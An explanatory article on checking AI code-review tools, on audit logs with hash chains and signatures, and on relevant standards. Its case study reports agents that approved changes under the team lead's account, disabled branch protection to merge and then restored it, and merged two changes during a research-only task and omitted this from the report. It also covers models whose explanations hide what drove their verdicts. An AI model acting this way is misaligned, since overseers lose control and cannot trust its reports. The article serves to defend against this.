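Knowing about the danger doesn't appear to be enough to make developers check agent actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of agent action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Those who knew of a problem may use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved some type of agent action without a close look. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which people relied too much on AI despite explicit warnings.

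AI advice can also draw attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers found more minor problems when they had an AI-written review. The review did not increase the number of serious problems they found, save them time or make them more confident.

People did better in a legal experiment reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where those who checked court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They judged each legal requirement separately, which may have helped. A code reviewer could likewise answer separate questions, such as "Can a customer still get another customer's invoice through the mobile app?", before deciding whether to approve the patch.

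### Testing the escalation path

A team can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. One request might recommend a patch that leaves the mobile app vulnerable, and another might recommend dismissing a real finding. The planted requests must look like ordinary ones and arrive at busy times as well as quiet ones. The release system blocks the planted revisions, as it does with planted flaws, and the reviewer learns the correct answer right after deciding.

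A team that plants four requests a month would have 40 after ten months. If reviewers catch 24 of them, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. A sample of 40 is enough to show whether human review catches most wrong recommendations or hardly any, but too small to rank individual reviewers. Seeing their results may also help reviewers improve. Dissanayake's participants caught 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain.

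The override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that people reject, is informative only when the team compares it with the tool's error rate. About 86% of the example team's flags are false, so a reviewer who upholds nearly all of them isn't checking. If one in five AI-written patches that pass their tests is wrong, an override rate of 2% on those patches suggests that reviewers are missing most of the wrong ones. Only four in 886 clearances are wrong, so even careful reviewers should override almost none of them. Planted errors are a better test of whether reviewers are checking clearances.

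The team should measure response time both from when the request is sent and from when the person opens it. Yu and colleagues found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers commented less, so a slow answer doesn't prove that someone read carefully. The team should look at the median, the slowest tenth of answers, and approvals that took seconds. The researchers also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

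Finally, the team should test the deadlines with two drills. In one, someone sends a request at 3 a.m. on a Saturday while the first person's phone is off, then checks that the deputy gets the call. In the other, nobody answers, and the shop's invoice downloads should switch off within the agreed time.

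## What the audit log must record

GitHub records the account, revision and time of every approval. At Bashi AI, a London start-up, these records were complete, but for more than a quarter of recent merges nobody could tell from them whether a person had decided anything. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened.

### The Bashi AI study

Bashi AI makes software that reads confidential financial documents for lenders. Its engineering team is Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers, all of whom used AI agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and every session used Manji's own GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' changes and relayed approvals, and another merged changes.

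Manji studied all 786 changes that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them to agents. From 3 October, branch protection stayed on continuously, and every merge into the main branch needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. The team made 263 such merges by the end of the study, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, and GitHub's records showed the required approval and test for all of them.

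Manji then compared those records with the transcripts that Claude Code had saved, looking for the command that had submitted each approval. Since 28 September, Manji's account had approved 86 of the engineers' changes, and an agent had submitted all of those approvals. Manji checked 15 of the matches between transcripts and approvals by hand and found no errors. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval was one of these agent-submitted ones.

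The approvals satisfied the rule because branch protection compares accounts, and a different account had opened each change. In 57 of the 71 cases, the engineer's change also showed signs of an agent's work. In those cases, an agent had helped write the code and another agent had submitted the approval, but the record looked as if one colleague had checked another's work.

Some of these approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no note of which were which, so nobody can sort them now, including the person whose name is on them. Some of the 71 probably had a careful human decision behind them, so it would be wrong to count them all as changes that no person looked at.

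The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the agents' findings and deciding what to post.

This is a study of one small firm by its own technical lead, who chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. Enforcement was continuous for two weeks, and no outsider has rerun the analysis. The 27% therefore can't be generalized to other companies, but the underlying problem can arise wherever agents use people's accounts. Manji's report is easier to believe because most of it is unflattering to Manji.

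### Four more gaps in the record

On 29 September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency, the team's merge script switched enforcement for administrators off before each merge and back on afterwards. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so anyone who checked it later would have seen the restored rules in force. Manji could reconstruct the gaps only from transcripts and the team's own change log. Agents issued every rule change that Manji found in the transcripts.

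On 1 October, the merge script recorded four changes as passing their tests. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth was merged before any test had started. The script had read a summary status for each change instead of the result of the required test.

On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the code of the next change, so six of the approvals were for outdated code, and the tests on the new code started 8 to 11 minutes too late. GitHub allowed this because the merges went into working branches, which the team had chosen not to protect. The combined change got a new approval and passed a test before it reached the main branch, as the team's rule required. But a later count of approvals from an export of GitHub's data would include the six for outdated code.

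Two days later, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded both as ordinary ones, and the team merged the changes without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead and approve once the condition is met.

### Checking each merge against its evidence

Manji wrote a check that works out from GitHub's records whether each merge had its evidence in place, without assuming that the rules were on at the time. It has four steps:

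1. Find the last revision of the change before it merged.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, from an account other than the author's, that came before the merge. Ignore approvals that GitHub dismissed or that the reviewer later replaced.
3. Among the runs of the required test on that revision that started before the merge, take the latest. It must have passed, and it must have finished before the merge.
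4. If the approval or the test is missing, record the reason.

The program has to request every attempt at the test because GitHub returns only the latest one by default, so a rerun after the merge could hide an earlier failure.

Until 27 September, while administrators could still merge without approval, only 103 of 391 merges passed the check. In the team's first week under the rule, 41 of 59 passed. After that, all 263 merges into the main branch passed, and the only failures elsewhere were the six linked changes. The check found the merges made while the rules were off and the four false test results. Checking 786 changes takes only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run the check every night and report the result for each branch.

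The check also passes all 71 merges that rested on an agent's approval, because it compares accounts, as branch protection does. It would accept a conditional approval too. It also doesn't show what the required test contained. On 7 October, Bashi AI replaced its single test job with several jobs that reported under the same name, so "test passed" meant something different after that date. A team should keep a dated list of what its required test includes.

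### Recording who decided

A log needs one entry for the person who made a decision and another for the account that carried it out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a requirement) as separate entries, each with its reason and scope. Many organisations record this information in emails, if at all.

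If an agent can write the log entry that records who made a decision, that entry is only the agent's claim. The decision has to come through a channel that no agent can use, such as an approval from an account whose password and keys no agent holds. Each agent then needs its own account.

Separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an account open a change also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes using a code-owners file, which sets who must approve edits to which files, and listing only people in it. Agents could still comment on changes, but their approvals would not count. Only people should be able to edit the file. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not yet tried this, and its agents were still using the lead's account.

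A team that lets the tool approve changes to some files on its own can leave those files out of the owners' list. For those changes, the log should record that the tool made the decision, which version of the policy allowed it, and who is responsible for that policy.

GitHub already applies a related rule to its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval. The rule depends on GitHub knowing that Copilot did the work. At Bashi AI, agents acted under people's names, so this kind of rule would not have worked there.

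Written instructions are a poor substitute for these limits. In August, a Bashi AI agent merged two changes even though its instructions were to research a question and take no action. The agent's report did not mention the merges, and Manji found out about them from a routine query. Of 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

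The team should also write down what a person's approval means. When two Bashi AI engineers were asked whether they had read and understood every changed line in agents' work, one answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. An approval that means "I checked the agents' findings and accept the change" can be reasonable, but an outsider will assume that the approver read the code. Reviewers seem to want this clarity too. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that people who review AI-written changes value clear statements of who owns the code and where it came from.

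### The record, field by field

In this example, the team runs the online shop and an AI agent wrote the patch for the invoice flaw. The table shows a complete record of the merge, with invented names and numbers.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the invoice patch |
|---|---|---|
| Change and revision | Exactly which code is this about? | Change 2214, into the main branch; approved revision 7c41e9; merged as b803fa; the tool skipped no files |
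| Tool and model version | Which model gave the verdict? | Review tool 3.2; the team requested Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered |
| Instructions and configuration | What had the team told the tool to do? | Review instructions, version 18, from the main branch; one pass; no authority to approve invoice code |
| Material read | What could have influenced the verdict? | Six code files, the customer's report, the exploit and a static analyser's report, with copies |
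| Actions taken | What did the tool do? | Searched for every use of the invoice function; ran the exploit on both versions; edited nothing |
| Output | What did the tool conclude? | No vulnerability found; link to the full text |
| Validation evidence | What supports that conclusion? | The exploit works on the old code and fails on 7c41e9; login, checkout and bulk-download tests pass; nobody tested the accountants' monthly downloads |
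| Who decided | Who accepted the change, and on what basis? | Priya Nair, security engineer, after reading the patch and the test results; no conditions; aware of the missing test |
| Who carried it out | Which accounts acted? | Patch agent wrote the code at Tom Brandt's request; Nair's account approved; merge agent merged, session 5519 |
| Time | Did the evidence come before the merge? | 3 December 2026, UTC: tests finished 13:22, approval 13:41, merge 13:43 |
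| Release reached | Where is this code running? | Release 481, live from 15:05 |

When the accountants find at the end of the month that they can't download any invoices, the team can use this record to find the cause. It shows that the patch went out in release 481, that nobody had tested the accountants' access, and that Nair knew this and accepted the risk. The team can then ask why it had no such test. GitHub's record alone would show only that Nair approved the change and that the tests passed.

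Programs should fill in every field except the decision, using data from the code platform, the model provider and the test system. The tool being audited should not write its own record. Some fields are harder to record correctly than they look.

**Revision.** The log must link the commit hash that the reviewer approved to the hash that ends up in the shared code. The two differ when a team merges by squashing, as many do, because squashing combines all the commits in a change into a single new one with a new hash. Without the link, someone who starts from a faulty release can't find the approval.

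The log must record which model version answered each request, because it may not be the one that the team requested. Security work makes a switch more likely. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity tasks. When an automated check flags a request as offensive security work, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. The check covers everything that the model reads, so an exploit saved among the test files could trigger a switch during an ordinary review. Requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI similarly rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, though it expected this to affect very little traffic.

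A log that names only the requested model will sometimes be wrong, because a different model may answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, advise developers to read the usage data in each response, which lists every model that handled the request. The team should also calculate the tool's recall separately for each model that answered. Otherwise a weaker model could review the most security-sensitive changes while the team relies on the stronger model's recall figure.

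Software that calls the model directly does not switch automatically to another model when a request is blocked, unless the team sets this up. The request instead returns a refusal with status code 200, which normally means success. A logging program that checks only the status code would record a completed review. If the tool also treats a response without findings as approval, it will approve a change that no model reviewed. The log needs to record "refused" as a separate result, and the tool should send the refused change to a person.

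**Instructions.** The log should keep the version of the instructions the tool used for each review, because the current version may be different. This is especially important for tools such as Copilot, where a change's author can edit the instructions. Ojewale and colleagues would also version anything else that shapes the model's answer, including the definitions of the tools it can call and the documents it can search.

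The log needs separate fields for the material an agent read and the evidence that validates its verdict, because material can influence a verdict without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, makes this distinction. For example, if an agent acts on a false note in its memory, the log should show that the agent read the note but should not count the note as evidence.

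The audit log must record any notes the AI reviewer received from other tools, because they can change its verdict. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by giving AI reviewers notes from a static analyser, some of which falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These false assurances lowered some models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings did much less harm, because the models tended to check the code and reject them. If the log contained only the code and the verdict, a vulnerability missed because of a false note would look like the model's failure to understand the code, and nobody would think to repair the analyser.

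A hash is enough for files in the repository, as long as the team never deletes the history. The log must include full copies of web pages, security advisories and other tools' reports, because these can change or disappear.

### The tool's reasons are a claim to check

Most review tools explain their verdicts, but an explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right, and it may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict. An audit log that records the explanation as the reason for the decision may therefore be inaccurate.

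*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C. A function looks up an entry in a cache, removes the entry from the index, frees its memory and then writes its name to a log. Using memory after freeing it is a vulnerability, and the model correctly called the code vulnerable. But it blamed the step that removes the entry from the index, because an outdated comment suggested that this step freed the memory. A developer who trusted the explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

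The researchers had two security experts check explanations by four models and report that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with invented or unverifiable claims. That figure probably fits Claude Sonnet 5 better than the other three models. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside facts, such as earlier vulnerabilities, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three hardly ever cited outside facts. For each of the four models, between 19% and 34% of explanations relied on assumptions about code the model had not seen.

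In a larger test with six models, the researchers made each model set out its reasoning in a fixed form, which a program then compared with the code. The reasoning contained errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. For example, 39% of the records in both groups misdescribed when the code allocated or freed memory. The models may have made some of these errors because they filled in a complicated form badly, not because they misunderstood the code. Even so, a team can't expect to find the wrong verdicts by looking for bad explanations.

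Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, read 400 explanations by ten models and also found recurring errors, most often mistakes in understanding the code or in logic. In contrast, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that human raters gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks in 93.6% of evaluations. These raters scored explanations for correctness and comprehensiveness, whereas Hu and colleagues looked for individual claims the code did not support, which may account for some of the difference.

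A high score from a human reader also doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the verdict. Researchers test that by changing something in the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests whose prompts contained a hint such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the suggested answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

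AI models that judge other models' work can also omit from their explanations what influenced their decisions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. On factual questions, swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. An AI code reviewer could likewise be influenced by an author's name or a comment that says "security team approved" without mentioning it.

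The models in those two sets of tests are now old, but newer ones have not clearly improved. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested the model's written reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model's.

A team can use the same method on its own tool. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model Gemma 3 kept misreading a short function that returns a random number. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An AI agent ran investigations like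 this for about one or two dollars each.

Suppose the shop's tool clears a change to the invoice page and gives as its reason that an earlier step checks who owns the invoice. Someone can delete that step in a private copy of the code and have the tool review it several more times. If the tool still clears the change, the ownership check was probably not the reason for the verdict. This test takes too long to run for every review, but it is worth doing when a missed flaw has caused harm, because the team needs to know what to fix.

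For everyday use, the tool can state its reasons as separate claims that a program can check, such as "line 40 of the invoice code compares the customer with the owner". Hu and colleagues' program caught every contradiction they planted between a model's reasoning and its verdict, but only 53% to 68% of the errors they planted in the list of variables and operations. Detecting unsupported assumptions still required an AI judge, and GPT-4.1 caught fewer than half of them. Even if the invoice claim passed such checks, it would still need a test that requests another customer's invoice.

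The log should keep the tool's explanation under "output", never under "validation evidence". The explanation is worth keeping even if it played no part in the tool's verdict, because the person who approved the change may have read and believed it.

### Why the log must keep the output

The audit log must record the tool's output as well as the revision, the model and the instructions, because rerunning the review later may not reproduce that output. As described earlier, the same tool can give different answers on identical code. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers, and that companies change their models without changing how customers reach them. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by then.

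A rerun can also hide the tool's mistakes. Suppose the example team learns of the four vulnerable changes that its tool cleared in one month and reruns the reviews to see what the tool originally reported. If each run had an independent 80% chance of catching each flaw, the rerun would flag about three of the four. The team would then blame people for ignoring three warnings that the tool never gave.

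Teams should also check how long their tools keep records. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September, although the merges in the study began in July. If people discover 5% of hidden flaws each month, as in the earlier example, the transcripts will be gone before they find the other 95%. Teams should therefore copy each transcript into their log on the day of the review. Even at five megabytes per review, 1,000 reviews a month would take up only 60 gigabytes a year.

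## Protecting the log and answering an auditor

An auditor can't rely on a log if the tool it describes, or a person whose mistake it records, could have changed it. Wang and colleagues distinguish how a record is produced from how it is protected against later changes. They found that few of the 71 works they surveyed reported any such protection. A team needs to get both right, because protection doesn't correct a record that was false when the tool wrote it.

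### Collecting evidence from separate sources

If a review tool writes the only log of its own work, it can leave out a failed step or record a review that never happened, and there will be no other record to check it against. This can happen by accident. At Bashi AI, a script recorded tests as passed because it had read the wrong status. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) calls a tool's logging of its own work "self-recording" and recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key.

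The online shop could run a small program, a collector, that gathers evidence from four places.

| Source | Evidence | How the collector gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Code platform | Revisions, approvals, merges and changes to the merge rules | Reads it through a read-only account |
| Test system | The revision tested, start and finish times, result | Receives each result directly from the test system |
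| Gateway between the tool and the AI model | Each request and response, and the model that answered | Receives a copy of all traffic |
| Review tool | Verdict, explanation and reported actions | Accepts them from the tool and labels them as its claims |

The tool's account can add claims to the collector's store but can't edit or delete anything there. The tool must also have no way to reach the model except through the gateway, or some requests will go unrecorded.

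Each night a program matches the four sources by revision hash. Suppose the platform lists the example team's 1,000 changes for the month and the tool reports 1,000 reviews, but the gateway carried requests for only 994, so six reviews have no matching request. The gateway may have failed, or the tool may have reused old answers. The team should treat those six changes as unreviewed until it knows the cause.

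Sharif points out that a record written after an action can't prove that any check came before it. So the merge program should first record that it has found a valid approval and a passed test, wait for the collector to confirm, merge the change, and then record the result. If the collector is down, ordinary merges should wait.

### A hash chain of three records

A hash chain makes later edits to these records visible. Each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

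hash of record n = SHA-256(record n + hash of record n − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The table shows three records from the invoice patch, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column shows what a checker would calculate if someone later edited record 2.

| Record | Content | Stored hash | Recalculated after the edit |
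|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:22: the exploit fails on revision 7c41e9; nobody tested the accountants' downloads | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| 2 | 13:41: Priya Nair approves 7c41e9, aware of the missing test | 9d07 | 21fa |
| 3 | 13:43: the merge agent merges 7c41e9 as b803fa | c352 | 7e60 |

Suppose someone deletes the words "aware of the missing test" from record 2 after the patch locks out the accountants. The checker calculates the hash 21fa, but the log has 9d07, so it reports a mismatch. If the culprit replaces 9d07 with 21fa, record 2 passes. Record 3 then fails, because its stored hash, c352, was computed partly from 9d07, and the checker now gets 7e60.

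The program must write every record in one fixed form before hashing it. Otherwise a harmless difference, such as a change in the order of the fields, will change the hash and look like tampering.

One of the chain's four gaps is that it does not detect a false entry. If an agent had approved the patch through Nair's account, record 2 would have been wrong from the start, but all the hashes would still match.

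Linking the records does not detect an entry that was never written. If the test system never reported a failed test, the other records would still link together correctly. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. Comparing the sources, as in the nightly check, is the main way to find missing entries.

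The chain also doesn't reveal when records are deleted from its end. If someone deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain, and only a person who holds a copy of the third record or its hash can detect the deletion. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that counts the records before it. If the closing record is missing, someone may have deleted the end of the log, but a crash would also leave it missing.

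Finally, someone who controls the whole chain can rewrite it. After editing record 2, the culprit in the example only has to replace the hash c352 with 7e60. In a real log, they would have to replace every later hash too, but a computer could recalculate a year's worth in seconds.

### Signatures and outside copies

Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the test system signs record 1 and Nair signs record 2, the culprit can recalculate the hashes but can't produce Nair's signature on the edited text. This works only if the log's administrator and the AI agents can't use the signing keys. If the log server signs every record with a single key, its administrator can sign a rewritten log.

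Signatures also help against false entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature tied to the specific action, not just the approver's name. If Nair has to touch a physical security key to sign, an agent using her account can't approve a change on its own.

An outside copy of the latest hash makes it possible to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log or rewritten all of it. After the merge, the shop sends the latest hash, c352, to its auditor or a timestamping service. The hash reveals nothing about the records. If anyone later edits or deletes one of the three records, recomputing the log's hashes will no longer produce c352.

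| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with an outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record edited, later hashes unchanged | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| End cut off | Not detected | Not detected | Detected back to the last copy |
| Whole chain rewritten | Not detected | Detected, unless the culprit has the keys | Detected back to the last copy |
| False entry | Not detected | Not detected, but shows whose key signed it | Not detected |
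| Entry never written | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

The more often the shop sends a copy, the less an intruder can rewrite. If the last copy left at 13:00 and an intruder takes over the log server at 13:50, the intruder can rewrite all three records. If the shop also sends a copy after each merge, the records are safe from 13:43 onward. Nothing guarantees that what the server writes after the break-in is true.

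Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, so the shop doesn't need a blockchain to protect its log. They also conclude that a timestamping service may be the better choice for parties who agree on one in advance, and that a public blockchain is justified when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. Their blockchain prototype cost $2.30 per 100,000 records, so a team that writes 20,000 records a month would pay about 46 cents a month. The prototype caught every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, but that result follows from the mathematics and shows little about how well a team would run the system.

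An outside hash can prove that the log has changed but can't restore the original, so the shop also needs a full copy of the log on another system, with a different administrator. Someone must compare the log with the outside hashes on a schedule, or changes can go unnoticed.

### How long to keep the records

Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months for high-risk AI systems and six months for others. Both periods are short for security work. If 5% of the flaws still hidden are found each month, as in the earlier example, 26% will be found within six months, 46% within a year and 84% within three years. A team that deletes its log after a year could not explain how more than half of the flaws got through.

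The team can set two retention periods. The short chained records, which show who decided what and when, should be kept for as long as the code is in use and about a year afterwards. The full prompts and outputs can be deleted sooner, mainly because of what they contain but also because they take more space. Three years is reasonable for most of them, unless a law, a contract or an open investigation requires something else.

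### Secrets and personal data in stored prompts

The prompt for the invoice patch might include the customer's name and address, a working exploit and a database password left in the code. A log of such prompts is valuable to an attacker, partly because it describes flaws the team has not yet fixed.

A scanner should replace any passwords and keys in a prompt with markers before the collector stores it. The team must then change them, because the model's provider has already received them. The stored hash should cover the redacted text, and the record should show that the prompt was redacted.

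Personal data is harder to handle, because a person may have a legal right to have it erased and a hash chain is designed to reveal deletions. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design solves this by storing the encrypted prompts separately and keeping only short records in the chain, with a hash of each prompt. The shop can then delete the customer's prompt, including any backups, and the chain will still verify.

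Sharif instead replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the old record's hash so that a checker can accept the break. Anyone who can create a tombstone can hide an embarrassing record, so two people should approve each tombstone and write down the reason for it.

An attacker may be able to recover short or predictable text from its hash by guessing, although Sharif also writes that a hash can't be reversed to recover the original data. If a record contains the hash of a six-digit customer number, an attacker can hash all million possibilities in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the team stores that value with the prompt and deletes both together.

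### Access rights

No one who can approve or merge code should administer the log. Developers need to read the decisions about their own changes, but few of them need the stored prompts. Deleting anything should require two people, and the system should record who reads or deletes the prompts.

An auditor needs only a sample of the prompts but all the short records, to be sure that nobody has picked out the convenient ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each prompt its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But the keys in each batch are derived from a shared batch key, and anyone who obtains it can read everything in that batch.

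The team may also have to show an outsider one record without revealing the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible by hashing each record, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one remains. To prove that a record belongs to a batch of 1,024, the team only has to supply ten other hashes.

### Testing whether the log can answer a question

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, and investigators need to know which model version was in use, what instructions it had and who approved them. In many organisations, the answers are scattered across test logs, configuration files and emails.

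A team can find out whether it has this problem before an auditor does. Someone picks a random decision from six months ago and gives it to a colleague who took no part in it. For the invoice patch, the question could be who accepted the risk to the accountants' access, and on what evidence. The colleague has half a day, may use only the log, and must:

1. trace release 481 back to the merged code and the revision that Nair approved;
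2. recalculate the hashes and compare them with the outside copy;
3. check the signatures with the public keys that were valid on that day;
4. open the prompt, the instructions, the tool's output and the test results;
5. write down who decided, what they knew and which model answered.

The fourth step is likely to fail if the log contains links instead of copies. GitHub, for example, deletes the logs of test runs after 90 days by default. The step also commonly fails when someone has lost an encryption key or nobody has kept a former employee's public key.

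The sample should include a change the tool cleared, a warning somebody dismissed and a request the model refused, because teams tend to keep better records of approvals. Even if 20 random decisions all pass, up to about one in seven of the rest could still fail.

### Law, contract, standard and draft

Vendors often list laws and standards together, as if a team had to follow all of them. Their force differs greatly.

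| Text | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging articles | Law, with a postponed start | Companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, partly in application | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Contract | Businesses that handle payment-card data |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Voluntary audit, which customers may demand by contract | Companies that agree to the audit |
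| NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US federal agencies, otherwise voluntary or contractual | Agencies and some of their suppliers |
| SLSA source track and in-toto | Voluntary standards | Nobody, unless a contract requires them |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft | Nobody |

### What SOC 2 and the payment-card rules require

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls. Criterion CC8.1, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures before putting them into use. It does not specify a log format or whether the approver must be a person.

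The auditor's findings therefore depend heavily on how the company has described its controls. If the company has written that a second engineer approves every change, the auditor should report each approval by an AI tool as an exception. If it has written that the tool may approve changes only to help pages, the auditor can test whether the tool stayed within that limit.

The auditor usually tests a sample. If 1% of merges had no valid approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 78% of the time. A nightly check of every merge is better evidence, as long as the list of merges comes from the code platform and not the tool.

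PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard, which binds a shop through its contracts with banks and payment companies. Version 4.0.1 lets a shop review its own software manually or with automated tools. If people review the code, requirement 6.2.3.1 calls for a reviewer other than the author and for management approval before release. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for every change to a live system to have a stated reason, an assessment of its security impact, tests, a way to return to a secure state and documented approval by "authorized parties". It is unclear whether an AI tool can be an authorized party, so the shop should ask its assessor before relying on the tool's approval.

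The standard also requires businesses to protect audit logs from alteration and keep them for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. These rules apply to systems that handle card data or can affect its security, which may include the system that releases the shop's payment code.

### NIST SP 800-53, SLSA and in-toto

NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. These are the most relevant ones:

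| Control | Requirement |
|---|---|
| AC-5 | Separate duties so that one person can't misuse the system alone |
| CM-3 and CM-5 | Review, approve and record changes, and restrict who can make them |
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result and who was involved |
| AU-9 | Protect logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion |
| AU-10 | Keep evidence that a person or program performed an action |
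| AU-11 | Keep logs for a period that the organisation sets |

Optional additions to AU-9 cover storing logs on a separate system, protecting them cryptographically and requiring two people to approve any deletion. NIST's standard selection for systems where a failure would do the most harm includes the first two. In August 2025, NIST added SI-2(7), which calls for finding the root cause when a software update fails.

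SLSA is an open standard for protecting software from tampering on its way from author to user. Version 1.2 has a source track with four levels. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a preserved history, Level 3 continuously enforced technical rules, and Level 4 review by two people. If enforcement of a rule is interrupted, even for seconds, as happened at Bashi AI, continuity is broken and the team has to establish the rule again from a new revision.

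SLSA Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to each change on a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI tool's approval doesn't count. An agent wrote and submitted the invoice patch, so someone besides Nair would also have to approve it.

In-toto provides a standard format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies the software by its hash, contains a claim about it and is signed by whoever makes the claim. For example, the shop's test system could sign a statement that revision 7c41e9 passed the checkout test. Another company could verify the signature without access to the shop's systems, but it would still have to trust the test.

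### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that companies supply on the EU market. It usually doesn't cover a website alone. It probably covers the shop's mobile app and those of the shop's own servers that the app depends on.

The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The log shows when the company learned of the attack. If the tool escalated a report of an attack on Friday evening and nobody opened it until Monday, the company may have to argue about when the 24 hours began.

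Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. They include fixing vulnerabilities without delay, listing the product's components and keeping technical documentation for at least ten years. The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, but this applies to the product in use, not to reviews of its code.

### When the AI Act's logging articles apply

The EU AI Act's logging articles apply only to high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article does not specify a log format or require tamper evidence. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

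Other articles cover how long to keep logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute describes the same six-month minimum in Article 26(6) for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

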